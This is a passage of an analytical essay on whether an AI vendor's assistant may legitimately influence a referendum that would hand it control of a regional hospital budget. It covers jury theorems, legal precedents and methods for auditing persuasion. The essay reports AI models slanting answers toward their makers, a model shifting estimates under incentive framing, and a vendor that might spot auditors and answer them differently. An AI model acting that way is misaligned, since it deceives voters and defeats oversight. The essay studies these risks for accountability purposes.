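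Alonso and Câmara argue that voters wouldn't keep to a refusal to approve anything without a perfect test. If the vendor ran a very good but imperfect test and the plan passed, most voters would want to approve it, whereas a two-thirds rule binds them whatever the test result. But high thresholds also block good plans that the vendor can't prove to be good.

### Many separate influences

An independent mandate might require voters' opinions to come from enough separate sources that no one source decides the result. This might provide safety even if no single source can be trusted. A theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785 supports this condition mathematically. Suppose a question has a right answer, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of voting for it, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the majority becomes more likely to be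 right as more people vote, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

A majority vote can be right much more often than each individual voter. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that if each voter is right 51 percent of the time, the majority will be right 62 percent of the time with 250 voters and about 98 percent of the time with 10,001.

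Now suppose 1,000 of the 10,001 voters ask the same AI source and vote as it suggests. The other 9,001 still favour the right answer, but only by about 180 votes on average and almost never by more than 500. When the source is wrong, its followers' 1,000 votes more than cancel that lead. The result almost always matches the source's suggestion, so the majority is right about as often as the source is. The table shows how this changes with the number of followers.

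| Voters who follow the source | Majority right if the source is right 51 percent of the time | Majority right if the source is right 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 percent | 98 percent |
| 200 | 75 percent | 95 percent |
| 400 | 52 percent | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 51 percent | 90 percent |

In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) gives a limit on the share of voters who can follow a leader before Condorcet's guarantee may fail for large electorates. In a choice between two options, the guarantee holds, however bad the leader, as long as the chance that a voter follows the leader is below d / (1 + d), where d is a voter's chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. For voters who are right 51 percent of the time, d is 0.02 and the limit is just under 2 percent. For voters who are right 60 percent of the time, it is about 17 percent. If the region's voters are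 right only 51 percent of the time, about 2,000 followers among the 100,000 voters are enough to reach the limit, which is one in 25 of the assistant's users.

In the last column of the table, following a source that is right 90 percent of the time lowers the majority's accuracy from 98 percent to 90, even though the source is far more accurate than any of these voters. *Are good leaders truly good?*, a 2023 paper in *Analysis*, likewise argues that the theorem can fail when the leader's opinions are reliable.

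Estlund had defended the opposite view, that deferring to a leader can make voters more competent without making them dependent on one another. He proved this possible with an example of two voters and a leader who doesn't vote. (He admitted that a leader without a vote was unrealistic, but an AI system has no vote.) The leader is right 80 percent of the time. Each voter agrees with the leader 60 percent of the time and is right 60 percent of the time, up from 55 percent in a comparison case without deference. The two voters are both right 36 percent of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires.

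The example is sound, but its probabilities are peculiar. When the leader is right, the two voters are both right less often than chance would predict, 32.5 percent of the time instead of 39 percent. When the leader is wrong, they are always both right or both wrong. These opposite tendencies cancel out exactly. Nothing suggests that the errors of thousands of people who put the same question to the same assistant would cancel out in this way.

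Voters can make the same errors without talking to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish opinions that affect each other from opinions that share a cause. In their example, jurors are all more inclined to see the good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. No juror influences another, yet one juror's vote is evidence about the weather and so about the other votes. They add that if most voters blindly follow one leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. A secret ballot therefore doesn't make votes independent in the relevant sense, because people who vote alone have still seen the same evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out.

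Asking several chatbots helps less than it seems to. Suppose a voter consults five, each of which is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together once in 100,000 questions. If all five took their answer from the same web page, they will be wrong together once in ten. She sees the same unanimous answer in both cases. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note that real AI advisers are rarely independent, and cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent.

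Advisers that really are independent will often disagree. If 20 of them are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two will dissent on about 61 percent of questions. Unanimity on a hard question is therefore a reason for suspicion, though it can also mean that the question was easier than it looked.

The condition has a counterexample too. If every voter in the region read only one study by the auditor, and that study was thorough and correct, a single source would have decided the result, but hardly anybody would think the vote worse for it. Public discussion also fails a strict version of the condition, since people who share what they know come to hold more similar beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that discussion widens each person's range of sources, even as it makes people's sources more similar.

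A better version of the condition is that voters' *errors* must not have a common origin. Under more realistic assumptions than Condorcet's, even a huge electorate is right only about as often as the evidence its members share points the right way. In the Encyclopedia's phrase, the group "cannot beat the facts". The 98 percent was therefore probably never achievable, and the auditor's study does no harm if it is as good as it looks. Separate sources are a safeguard when nobody can be sure that it is. The argument also assumes that the vote has a right answer. There is one to the question of whether the system would shorten waits, but there may not be one to the question of how to weigh waits against damp flats.

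### No influence by anyone who stands to gain

An interested party can get round every limit on its own speech by finding someone else to speak, as Alonso and Câmara show in an extension of their model. Instead of running a test, the politician privately shows the facts to an endorser of her choice, who then sends voters a message. If she can choose anybody, she does as well as she would with the best possible test. Her ideal endorser likes the proposal less than she does but more than the voters do. The region's vendor would look for a respected hospital manager who somewhat liked the idea.

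This suggests excluding influence by anyone who gains from the mandate. The condition covers paid endorsers, the vendor's investors and the trade association that is prepared to lie, whereas a rule about the vendor alone would miss them. It doesn't necessarily cover the hospital manager, who may gain nothing except seeing a project he likes go ahead.

The condition also silences patients waiting for operations, who stand to gain if the system works and have the best reason of anybody to speak. Meanwhile, the officials who now approve each transfer may lose their jobs if the proposal passes, but they remain free to campaign because they gain from a No vote. A rule that removes interested supporters and leaves interested opponents will favour the existing arrangement. Extending it to everyone with a stake in either result would be even-handed, but would exclude nearly everyone who knows anything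 about hospitals.

Suppliers of AI are the hardest to classify. A competitor's chatbot may not be a neutral source about the vendor's proposal. The competitor may want the next region's contract, in which case a Yes vote opens a market for it, or it may want this contract and prefer the vendor to fail. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested leaned towards AI in their estimates, whoever made them. A public assistant run by the region wouldn't solve the problem, because the regional government put the proposal on the ballot.

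A workable independence condition would count only direct stakes, as courts do. A judge steps aside if she owns shares in a company before her, but not because she has opinions about business. By that standard, the vendor, its investors and the people it pays would have to stay out of the debate, while patients, officials and competitors could speak. The condition would not remove a bias towards AI that every supplier shares.

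### A mandate the public can withdraw

Under the remaining candidate condition, a mandate counts if the people who gave it can later take it back. This works very well if the vendor won the referendum with a burst of AI conversations and then kept quiet. Most of the conversations' effect would have worn off by a second vote a year later, so voters could correct the mistake without anyone having to prove that the campaign was unfair.

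The condition fails if the influence continues. Once hospitals depend on the system, the vendor has more influence at the second vote than at the first.

Another problem is that the vendor, even if it says nothing, has a reason to stop testing a plan once voters approve it. Voters who approved a plan after it passed the lenient test think it has exactly a 50 percent chance of being good, which is the minimum they require. A bad result from any further test would end the vendor's mandate, and a good result would gain it nothing, so it is better off running no more tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who has already used its best test never wants to produce more information. Of the 60 plans that passed, 30 are bad, and the vendor is best placed to find out which ones but has an incentive not to.

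Requiring a larger majority for renewal would make the vendor test again, which an expiry date alone wouldn't do, since voters who were just convinced enough to approve the system are just convinced enough to renew it. If renewal takes a two-thirds majority, and 40 percent of voters want a 75 percent chance that the plan is good, the vendor's best test removes 20 of the 30 bad plans and none of the good ones. An independent evaluator could do better. The region would also have to keep enough trained staff to run the budget without the system, or voters who want to withdraw the mandate may feel they have to keep it.

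### Autonomy, accuracy and fairness

Some of the conditions protect autonomy, meaning that people form their opinions by their own judgment. Others protect accuracy, meaning that the decision is right, or fairness between rivals, meaning that supporters and opponents have an equal chance to reach voters.

| Condition | What it mainly protects | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Silence from the party that would hold power | Autonomy | Accuracy, if only that party has the facts; fairness, if opponents may still speak |
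| The same result without the influence | Autonomy | Few close votes can give a mandate |
| Only true, non-manipulative statements | Autonomy | Little, but it leaves the choice of facts to the speaker |
| Many separate influences | Accuracy, and fairness if rivals are among the sources | Agreement on good shared evidence |
| No influence by anyone who gains | Accuracy, by removing motives to mislead | Fairness, if it silences only supporters |
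| The public can withdraw the mandate | Accuracy over time, and fairness to the losing side | Stability |

Some of these conditions conflict. Silencing the vendor is unfair if its opponents may campaign, but silencing both sides, or everyone with a stake, leaves voters with few sources unless many well-informed people have no stake. So a region that wants many separate sources probably has to let interested parties speak, including the one that wants the mandate.

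Truthfulness, separate sources and the right to withdraw fit together much better, because each covers a weakness in another. The vendor's lenient test was truthful, but it was the voters' only source. Suppose a university also runs a test, which correctly classifies 80 percent of good plans and 80 percent of bad ones. Of the 60 plans that passed the vendor's test, the university passes 24 good and 6 bad ones, and voters approve only those 30. They make the right decision on 88 plans in 100, up from 70. A vendor that knew about the university's test in advance would redesign its own and win approval for about 43 plans in 100, still fewer than the 60 it won as the only source, and voters would be right on 80.

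This combination can also include a comparison with a neutral source, as a check on close results. Adding a rule of silence would make the other conditions largely pointless, because the vendor's truthfulness matters only if the vendor is allowed to speak.

Even a consistent combination can't always satisfy both accuracy and autonomy. Suppose a citizens' panel has 250 members who are each right 51 percent of the time, so that their majority is right 62 percent of the time. If an AI source is right 90 percent of the time, the panel would decide better by all following its advice, unlike the 10,001 voters, who would decide worse. Accuracy therefore favours handing the panel's judgment to the source, and gives the region no reason to consult a panel at all. Jury theorems don't supply one, because they concern only how often a decision is right. The region asked the panel in order to get permission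 from people who would have to live with the decision. If the members merely repeat the source's advice, the region learns only what the source recommends or, if the source is the vendor's assistant, that the vendor wants the contract.

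## Legal and company rules against influencing one's own authorization

Long before chatbots, courts had to decide how far those in power may influence the vote that renews or extends their power. Nearly all of these cases concerned governments, but the vendor in the invented region is a private company. The judges' reasons therefore matter as much as their rulings, because only some of those reasons apply to the vendor.

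### A government that advertises before an election

Before West Germany's federal election of October 1976, the governing coalition spent public money on advertisements and brochures about its achievements. The opposition Christian Democrats complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in March 1977 that the government had violated the constitution.

The court had already stated the idea behind the ruling in 1966, in a case about public money for political parties. It held that the people must form their opinions in a free and open process. According to the headnotes in APuZ's *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur Parteienfinanzierung* (1966), this process must run from the people to the organs of the state and not the other way round. This is close to a constitutional rule against the state influencing its own authorization.

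In 1977 the court did not apply the rule literally, which would have stopped a government from explaining anything. *Zulässigkeit der Öffentlichkeitsarbeit von Regierungen in zeitlicher Nähe zu Wahlterminen* (2007), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), summarises the limits the court set. A government may use public money to describe its plans and record if the information is factual and objective, because citizens need it to take part in politics. It may not use the money to help the governing parties or fight the opposition, since it would then be advertising to voters to stay in power.

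The court named several signs that government publicity has become campaigning, such as a brochure that reads like advertising and contains little information, or an increase in official advertisements before a vote when nobody needs the facts in them. The ban covers measures likely to influence a campaign, even if nobody intended them to. Shortly before an election, even an accurate and sober report on the government's achievements can break the rule if the government distributes many copies at considerable expense. During that period, the government must stop its publicity work, except for neutral information required by an urgent event. Before the 2013 election, the period lasted five months.

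Two of these tests suit AI systems well. Because intention doesn't matter, they would cover an assistant that training has accidentally made reassuring, which Aytac's account of domination leaves out. Because quantity matters, they could also cover an assistant that fits 37 true claims into one conversation, which a rule about truthfulness would allow. But the duty applies only to organs of the state.

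The remedy is also weak. In 1977 the judges declared that the government had broken the rule, but the election result stood. The constitutional court can act faster against a single statement. In November 2015, before a Berlin demonstration by the right-wing party AfD, the education minister, Johanna Wanka, issued a press release saying that voters should show the "red card" to the AfD rather than to the chancellor (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2018). On the day of the demonstration, three judges ordered Wanka to take the release off her ministry's website. The final judgment, which applied the duty of neutrality outside election campaigns too, came more than two years later, after her term had formally ended.

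Governments can also use the 1977 ruling to justify publicity. The German federal government's page *Right to information* cites it as the source of a duty to inform the public comprehensively, because people can approve or reject only what they know about. A rule requiring silence would create the same conflict in the region.

### Public money in a ballot campaign

In June 1974 Californians approved $250 million in bonds for parks and recreation. A day earlier a taxpayer, Sam Stanson, had sued the director of the state parks department, William Penn Mott, for using more than $5,000 of public money to promote the measure. Stanson alleged that the department had printed promotional material, sent out leaflets by a private group that supported the bonds, paid for speeches and travel, and assigned three employees to the measure. A lower court dismissed the case before trial, so the Supreme Court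 of California had to assume these allegations were true when it decided *Stanson v. Mott* (1976).

The court ruled unanimously that a public agency may not spend public money to promote one side of a ballot campaign unless the legislature has clearly allowed it. It didn't decide whether a legislature could constitutionally allow such spending.

The court reasoned that public money belongs equally to people on both sides of the question. It took this principle from its 1927 ruling against a Los Angeles electricity board that had spent more than $12,000 of public money promoting bonds to expand its own system. The court also reasoned that the country's founders had feared officials would use their power to keep themselves or their allies in office.

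The department could still inform voters, as long as it gave a "fair presentation" of the facts. The court borrowed this standard from a New Jersey case about a school board whose 18-page booklet was mostly factual but included pages urging people to vote Yes. A fair presentation has to include a proposal's bad consequences, such as higher taxes, as well as its good ones, such as better schools. Posters, bumper stickers and broadcast advertisements are clearly campaigning, while fairly answering a citizen's request for information is not. For brochures that fell in between, the court looked at "style, tenor and timing" and admitted that no fixed rule would settle every case.

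This distinction depends on officials answering few questions and printing many posters. The vendor's assistant only answers questions, and it could run an entire campaign that way. A judge can compare a brochure's style and tenor with those of other brochures, because everyone received the same one. Under the California standard, each of the assistant's answers would still have to be a fair presentation, but somebody would have to read the answers to check.

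If Stanson proved his case, the court could declare the spending improper and, if more was threatened, forbid it. Mott would have to repay the money himself only if he had failed to take reasonable care. The vote stood either way, because Stanson had lost his attempt to have the election set aside. He had cited no legal ground for it and had not claimed that the spending changed the outcome. Officials therefore risked, at most, repaying about one dollar for every $50,000 of bonds.

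The rule also depends on opponents who watch for violations. In California these include the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Foundation, whose *Can a public entity spend public money on a campaign* explains the ruling and announces that the foundation will act against agencies that use public money to campaign for higher taxes. Supporters of a tax have no similar reason to look for violations by the agency that proposed it.

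Private spending on ballot measures is not limited in this way. California had capped spending for or against statewide measures, and the Supreme Court of California (1976) considered a challenge to those caps the same year as Stanson's case, just after the US Supreme Court ruled on limits to candidates' spending in *Buckley v. Valeo*. According to a later opinion published by FindLaw, the California court found that *Buckley*'s free-speech reasoning applied to ballot measures. So a company that hopes to build the parks may spend as much as it likes in favour of the bonds, though the parks department may not spend $5,000.

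### A wrong figure in a Swiss referendum

In February 2016 Swiss voters rejected an initiative to stop the tax system from penalising married couples, by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152. Most cantons had voted Yes, but a constitutional change needs a majority of both voters and cantons. In its official explanation, the government had told voters that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-income couples and many retired ones. In June 2018 it corrected the 80,000 to 454,000 because the original count had left out couples with children.

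In *1C_338/2018* (2019), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote. The Swiss constitution guarantees that no result counts unless it faithfully expresses the voters' free will, and official information must be objective and transparent. The court found that the figure was wrong and that the government had presented it as a fact when it was an unreliable estimate, based on 2001 data that officials knew was out of date.

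Swiss law doesn't allow the court to review the government's explanation directly. The judges therefore asked whether voters could have formed a sound opinion from everything available to them, including the press and the parties. Voters could not, because only the federal administration had the underlying data. Other people repeated the number on television, in newspapers and in parliament, but nobody outside the administration could correct it. The region's voters would be in a similar position if the only figures on the AI administrator's performance came from its vendor.

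The court then had to decide whether the error mattered enough. About 27,500 No voters, or 1.7 percent of them, would have had to vote Yes to reverse the popular majority. The government argued that a survey showed most opponents had objected instead to the initiative's definition of marriage as a union between a man and a woman. The judges declined to use the survey because nobody can determine which argument persuaded each voter. They held that the irregularities had *possibly* influenced the result, and that this was enough.

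This standard avoids much of the difficulty with a counterfactual mandate, because the court could find a serious possibility of a different result without determining how the vote would have gone. But it also opens any close vote to challenge. Swissinfo's *Historic verdict could force Swiss re-vote on family tax breaks* (2019) reports that critics feared a flood of complaints that would undermine direct democracy.

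Swiss courts apply a stricter test when somebody discovers an error long after the vote, since people need to be able to rely on the law. The court let a corporate tax reform stand even though voters had approved it on the basis of poor information, taking into account that the law was already in force and that many companies had made arrangements under it. The marriage vote was easier to annul because voters had rejected the proposal, so there was no law to undo.

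In the region, a wrongly won No is therefore easier to correct than a wrongly won Yes. If the vendor's misleading figures come to light two years after a Yes vote, clinics will have reorganised their work around the system, and a court using the Swiss approach would have to count that dependence, which the mandate itself created, in favour of keeping the system.

Annulment doesn't guarantee a second vote either. In June 2019 the Schweizerischer Bundesrat (2019), the federal cabinet, revoked its validation of the result by decree. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, no federal vote had been overturned before. The committee behind the initiative then withdrew it, and the Tribunal fédéral's *Initiative « Pour le couple et la famille »* (2020) reports that the court allowed this. The vote, which had been based on a false figure, was therefore never repeated.

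An older Swiss case is closer to the vendor's situation, because the authority that interfered had its own power at stake. The district of Laufen belonged to the canton of Bern, and its voters rejected a move to the neighbouring canton of Basel-Landschaft by 56.7 percent. In 1988 the court annulled that vote because the Bernese government had helped finance the campaign. In a new vote in 1989, a narrow majority chose to leave. Other things, including anger at Bern, may have changed between the votes, but few annulments have given as good a sign that the influence mattered.

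Private campaigners in Switzerland have much more freedom. Lubishtani and Flattet (2019) explain in *La démocratie directe face à la manipulation de l'information par des particuliers* that the courts accept that some false and exaggerated claims will circulate, because rivals can contest them, the authorities can correct them, and voters can usually recognise exaggeration. The courts could annul a vote over a private campaigner's falsehood only if it came too late for anyone to answer or for voters to check, and probably changed the result. When they wrote, the federal court had never had to judge a vote on those grounds.

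Lubishtani and Flattet think that a manipulator who hides behind fake accounts could meet the conditions, because concealing who is speaking misleads voters about whose interests are involved. An assistant that openly belongs to the vendor doesn't conceal this. But its answers weaken the main reason for tolerating private falsehoods, because rivals can't contest what it tells one person in private, whether in the last week or the first.

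### Romania's annulled presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been far behind in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed that result on 2 December. Two days later the president's office published declassified intelligence reports about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already started voting.

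The reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign in which about 25,000 accounts became very active in the last two weeks. They also described payments to people who promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The judges held that undeclared money and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had distorted voters' choice and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

The reports were better evidence of a campaign than of who had run it or what effect it had. They compared its methods with Russian operations elsewhere but did not prove that Russia was responsible. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. Nobody showed how many voters the videos had persuaded. The Swiss court also had no estimate of how many votes had changed, but it knew which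 statement was false and who had made it.

In January 2025 the Venice Commission published guidance on cases like this. It accepted that violations in online campaigning and campaign finance could justify annulling an election, but only in exceptional circumstances and where they may have affected the result. It advised courts to give reasons, let the parties respond, and not rely solely on classified intelligence, because nobody outside could check it. Its code for referendums calls for a power to annul the vote where irregularities may have affected the outcome. The code lets authorities take a side in a referendum, unlike in an election, but not campaign excessively for that side or spend public money on campaigning.

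Romania repeated the election in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won the first round with 41 percent but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who received about 54 percent. The rerun does not show how the first election would have ended without the TikTok campaign, because the candidates were different and the annulment had itself become a campaign issue. The Swiss judges had noted that, in general, nobody can repeat a vote under the same conditions.

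### Statutes on advertising and AI

If the region were in the European Union, its vendor would be subject to two laws that apply to private companies. The first, the regulation on political advertising, has applied since October 2025 and requires labels that name the sponsor and the vote concerned. It covers messages designed to influence a vote, whether someone pays to place them or an organisation produces them in-house. A vendor that told its assistant to recommend the proposal might therefore have to label the answers as political advertising. However, legislators mainly had conventional advertisements in mind, and a slightly slanted answer to an ordinary question doesn't obviously count as a message designed to influence anyone.

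The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that reassured voters with invented savings might be using deceptive techniques, but it is harder to argue that a Yes vote significantly harms the person who cast it. The ban would probably not cover an assistant that only chose which true facts to present.

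The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, though a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027. The class would cover a chatbot built for a referendum campaign, but not a general assistant whose training has made it favour its maker's proposal, because the assistant is not intended to influence votes. The German test is wider because it also covers unintended influence.

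In the United States, more than twenty states have laws on AI-made political messages. Most require labels on realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates, or ban such fakes shortly before an election. These laws can conflict with free speech, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down California's restrictions on deceptive election content. States passed these laws in response to fake recordings, so they rarely cover an assistant that expresses a view in plain text.

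### What companies require of their own models

Company rules cover more of the vendor's likely conduct than the statutes do. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be even-handed on political subjects and should not influence people in ways it would be unwilling to disclose. It should also not help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Whether power is legitimate depends partly on how someone gains it, whether it remains accountable, and how openly the person acts.

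By those criteria, a model should refuse an operator's instruction to campaign secretly for the operator's own authority, even if officials count every vote correctly. An open campaign by a company that the public can later remove is a harder case, and the constitution gives no reason to refuse it.

OpenAI's Model Spec allows political persuasion aimed at a general audience but not manipulation tailored to particular people or groups. It also rules out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to use its services for political campaigning or lobbying. If a user asks an assistant about the referendum, the Model Spec requires an objective answer by default.

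OpenAI has reduced its safety testing for persuasion. Its Preparedness Framework lists the capabilities that could cause severe harm and sets out what the company must do before it releases a model that has them. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, arguing that its rules for models and customers, together with investigations of misuse, dealt with the problem better. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm on a large scale.

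OpenAI's choice not to set a threshold has some merit. A capability threshold suits a danger that begins at some level of skill, and persuasion doesn't seem to work that way. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested already beat champion debaters, largely through speed and length. But without a threshold, no particular test result obliges the company to hold back a model. Google DeepMind's threshold also wouldn't help the region much, because a few thousand changed votes on a hospital budget would hardly count as severe, large-scale harm.

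The more basic weakness is that the same company writes these rules, investigates breaches and can change the text. OpenAI's ban on campaigning binds its customers, and only OpenAI decides whether its own products follow the Model Spec. If the region's vendor broke a promise of neutrality, a consumer-protection authority might treat the promise as deceptive, but voters on the losing side would have no court in which to ask for the referendum to be annulled.

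### What binds a private operator

The table applies these rules to the region's vendor before the first vote, as if each were in force there.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Whether it would reach the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| German duty of neutrality | Organs of the state | No |
| California rule on public money | Public agencies | Only through an agency that pays for its campaign or passes on its material |
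| Swiss duty to inform objectively | Public authorities | No, though a late falsehood that probably changed the result could void the vote |
| EU rules on political advertising | Sponsors and publishers | Probably, if it tells the assistant to promote the proposal |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Providers and users of AI systems | Only for manipulation that causes significant harm |
| Company policies | The company's models and customers | As far as the company enforces them |

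The strict rules apply to the state. California, for example, expected a parks department spending $5,000 to stay neutral and present the facts fairly. The rules for companies mostly cover labeling, fakes and manipulation, and none of them requires a private party seeking public power to do either.

The courts' reasons for treating the state more strictly apply only partly to the vendor. Before the vote it spends its own money, so opponents can't complain that it is using theirs. But people may trust an assistant they use every day at least as much as a government leaflet. The vendor also has data that nobody else has, an advantage that was decisive in the Swiss case. And private campaigners are left free on the assumption that rivals can answer them, which doesn't hold for private conversations.

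The legal position changes once the vendor has won the contract. In its judgment, the Supreme Court of California warned against intervention in elections by "the current trustees of the public treasury". The judges were thinking of officials, but the phrase literally fits a company whose system moves money between hospitals and housing. It is unclear whether a court would extend the duty to a contractor. The case for doing so is strongest when the region next votes on the contract.

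The rules could also apply through the region's government. The parks department allegedly distributed a private group's leaflets, and the court counted distributing such material at public expense as campaigning. If the regional government put the vendor's assistant on its website to answer questions about the proposal, it would be doing much the same thing, and the duty of fair presentation would apply to the government.

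A law that required private companies to be neutral would raise serious free speech problems. Newspapers take sides in referendums, including ones that affect their owners, and few people would want a court to stop them. A narrower solution is to make neutrality a condition of the tender. Any company that bids to run the region's budget would have to agree that its products will present the proposal fairly or decline to discuss it, and to disclose any instructions it has given them about what to say. The restriction would apply only to firms that seek public power, and only on that subject. The vendor's competitors could still say what they liked about the proposal, which is unfair to the vendor, but it can avoid the restriction by not bidding.

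A tender condition needs a penalty. Cancelling the contract works in the first months, but later it would also punish the clinics that had come to depend on the system, the same problem that protected the Swiss tax reform. A large deposit that the vendor forfeits if it breaks the condition would hurt only the vendor.

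## What can be checked when AI is in most political communication

The vendor in the invented region would lose its deposit only if someone showed that its assistant had presented the proposal unfairly. Showing that unfair answers changed votes is much harder, and gets harder as more people use AI. Saturation means that nearly every voter's political information has passed through some AI system. The United States has not reached saturation, since 8 percent of American adults told Pew in October 2026 that they had used chatbots for election information. Some tests that work now will stop working if that share approaches 100 percent.

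### Changing one detail of the question

To test for bias, an auditor can ask an assistant about the region's proposal many times and change only who would run the system. The auditor needs only an account, so the vendor can't easily prevent the test.

A single answer won't reveal this kind of bias. Betley and colleagues asked models how many black spots there are on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, moved to 48 million, which it called its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed, and finished at 36 million. It gave a plausible reason for each step. The bias shows up only when somebody compares many such answers with answers given when the donation requires an estimate above the threshold.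 To measure models' loyalty to their makers, Finke and Casper used a design with 108,150 possible combinations of model, news story and question.

An auditor can cheaply collect a large sample of chatbot answers with a short program. Suppose the assistant favours the proposal in 55 percent of its answers when the vendor would run the system and in 50 percent when a rival would. To detect that difference, the auditor needs about 1,560 answers of each kind. This assumes the standard researchers usually use, which is a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80 percent chance, called power, of finding one that does.

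Betley and colleagues point out that a model may show no bias because it doesn't prefer either outcome, so a clean result on hospitals doesn't guarantee one on the next proposal. The developer interface may also give different answers from the app. A vendor could recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them differently, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. And an audit measures answers, so it can prove that the vendor broke a promise of neutrality without showing that any voter changed her mind.

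Auditors with the same access can look for errors that chatbots share. Greene (2026), in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*, reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 to inventing its survey data, calling the work an "experimental project" to expose weaknesses in the polling industry. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*, searched 151,872 answers it had collected from seven AI platforms since July and found Wedgewood's numbers in 869, covering 15 of 63 races. All seven platforms had repeated the figures, mostly from websites that compile polls, so a voter who compared three chatbots could have found the same invented poll in each.

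The nonprofit had been collecting these answers for three months, but it didn't know what to search for until a poll aggregator exposed the firm. Such an archive is useful for tracing a falsehood that someone else has already found.

### Reading the conversations

Audits show how an assistant answers auditors, but the logs of what it told voters are on the vendor's servers. Those logs would show whether voters with different concerns, such as a man with a bad knee and a family in a damp flat, got different accounts of the waiting lists, and whether the answers changed after an update two weeks before polling day. An auditor could also take real questions from the logs and ask them again with a rival's name in place of the vendor's, which would address the objection that test questions are artificial.

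Access to conversations mostly depends on the company's goodwill. Operators can count the political ones, since Anthropic has worked out how often Claude's users ask about elections. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, but only those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The region could instead require access in the tender, next to the neutrality condition. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because a vendor choosing which thousand conversations to hand over would pick favorable ones.

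People also use the assistant for letters, homework and presumably health questions, so an independent office would have to pick out the conversations about the proposal and remove names. That filter would miss influence that never mentions the proposal, such as a year of reassuring remarks about automation. Volunteers could hand over their own histories without the vendor's help, but they probably wouldn't be typical users.

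Logs also can't show what caused people's votes. If the users who asked the most questions voted Yes most often, they may already have been more in favor of the proposal.

### How many people a test needs

To measure an effect on opinion, researchers have to compare people who got the influence with similar people who didn't. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

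where d is the smallest difference the study should be able to find and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. On an agreement scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30, finding a 1-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 900, or about 14,100 people in each group. A vote is either Yes or No, so if Yes counts as 100 and No as 0, the standard deviation near an even split is 50, and a 1-point difference takes about 39,200.

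| Difference to be found | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 12.9 points of agreement, the AI systems' immediate effect in the persuasion experiments | 85 |
| 1.9 points of agreement, what remained after ten months | 3,900 |
| 1 point of agreement | 14,100 |
| 4 points of the vote, what the region's vendor needs | 2,450 |
| 1 point of the vote | 39,200 |
| 0.3 points of the vote, or 300 of the region's voters | 436,000 |

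Laboratory studies can detect large effects with very few people, but not the small effects that decide close votes. To detect the effect in the last row, which is about the size campaign texts might achieve, the two groups combined would need more than eight times as many people as the region has voters.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by questioning the same people before and after. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the study needs only 36 percent (1 − 0.8²) as many people, which brings 14,100 down to about 5,100. But if only half of a group uses the assistant, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people.

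### Leaving some people out

The vendor is best placed to create a comparison group. In a randomised holdout, a company withholds a feature from randomly chosen users. The assistant would decline to discuss the proposal with a random half of the users who asked about it, and both halves would later be surveyed about their opinions. Companies routinely run similar experiments, as Meta did with its AI characters, but they usually measure engagement rather than opinions.

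Researchers have already tried to measure how a platform affects votes. Before the 2020 US election, the economist Hunt Allcott and a large team that included Meta researchers had a randomly chosen group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Among 19,857 participants, the effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero. Deactivation may have reduced reported votes for Donald Trump, but the estimate did not meet the threshold the team had set in advance. Even with Meta's help and a sample this large, the study did not settle whether Facebook affected how people voted, which is the question most relevant to a mandate.

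A holdout in the region would be smaller. If 8 percent of its voters asked the assistant about the proposal, 8,000 people could be split into two equal groups, and comparing them can reliably detect a difference of about 1.9 points of agreement or more. That would be enough to detect a full campaign by the assistant but could miss a slight slant. The vendor would also be testing itself, unless the region's auditor assigned the groups.

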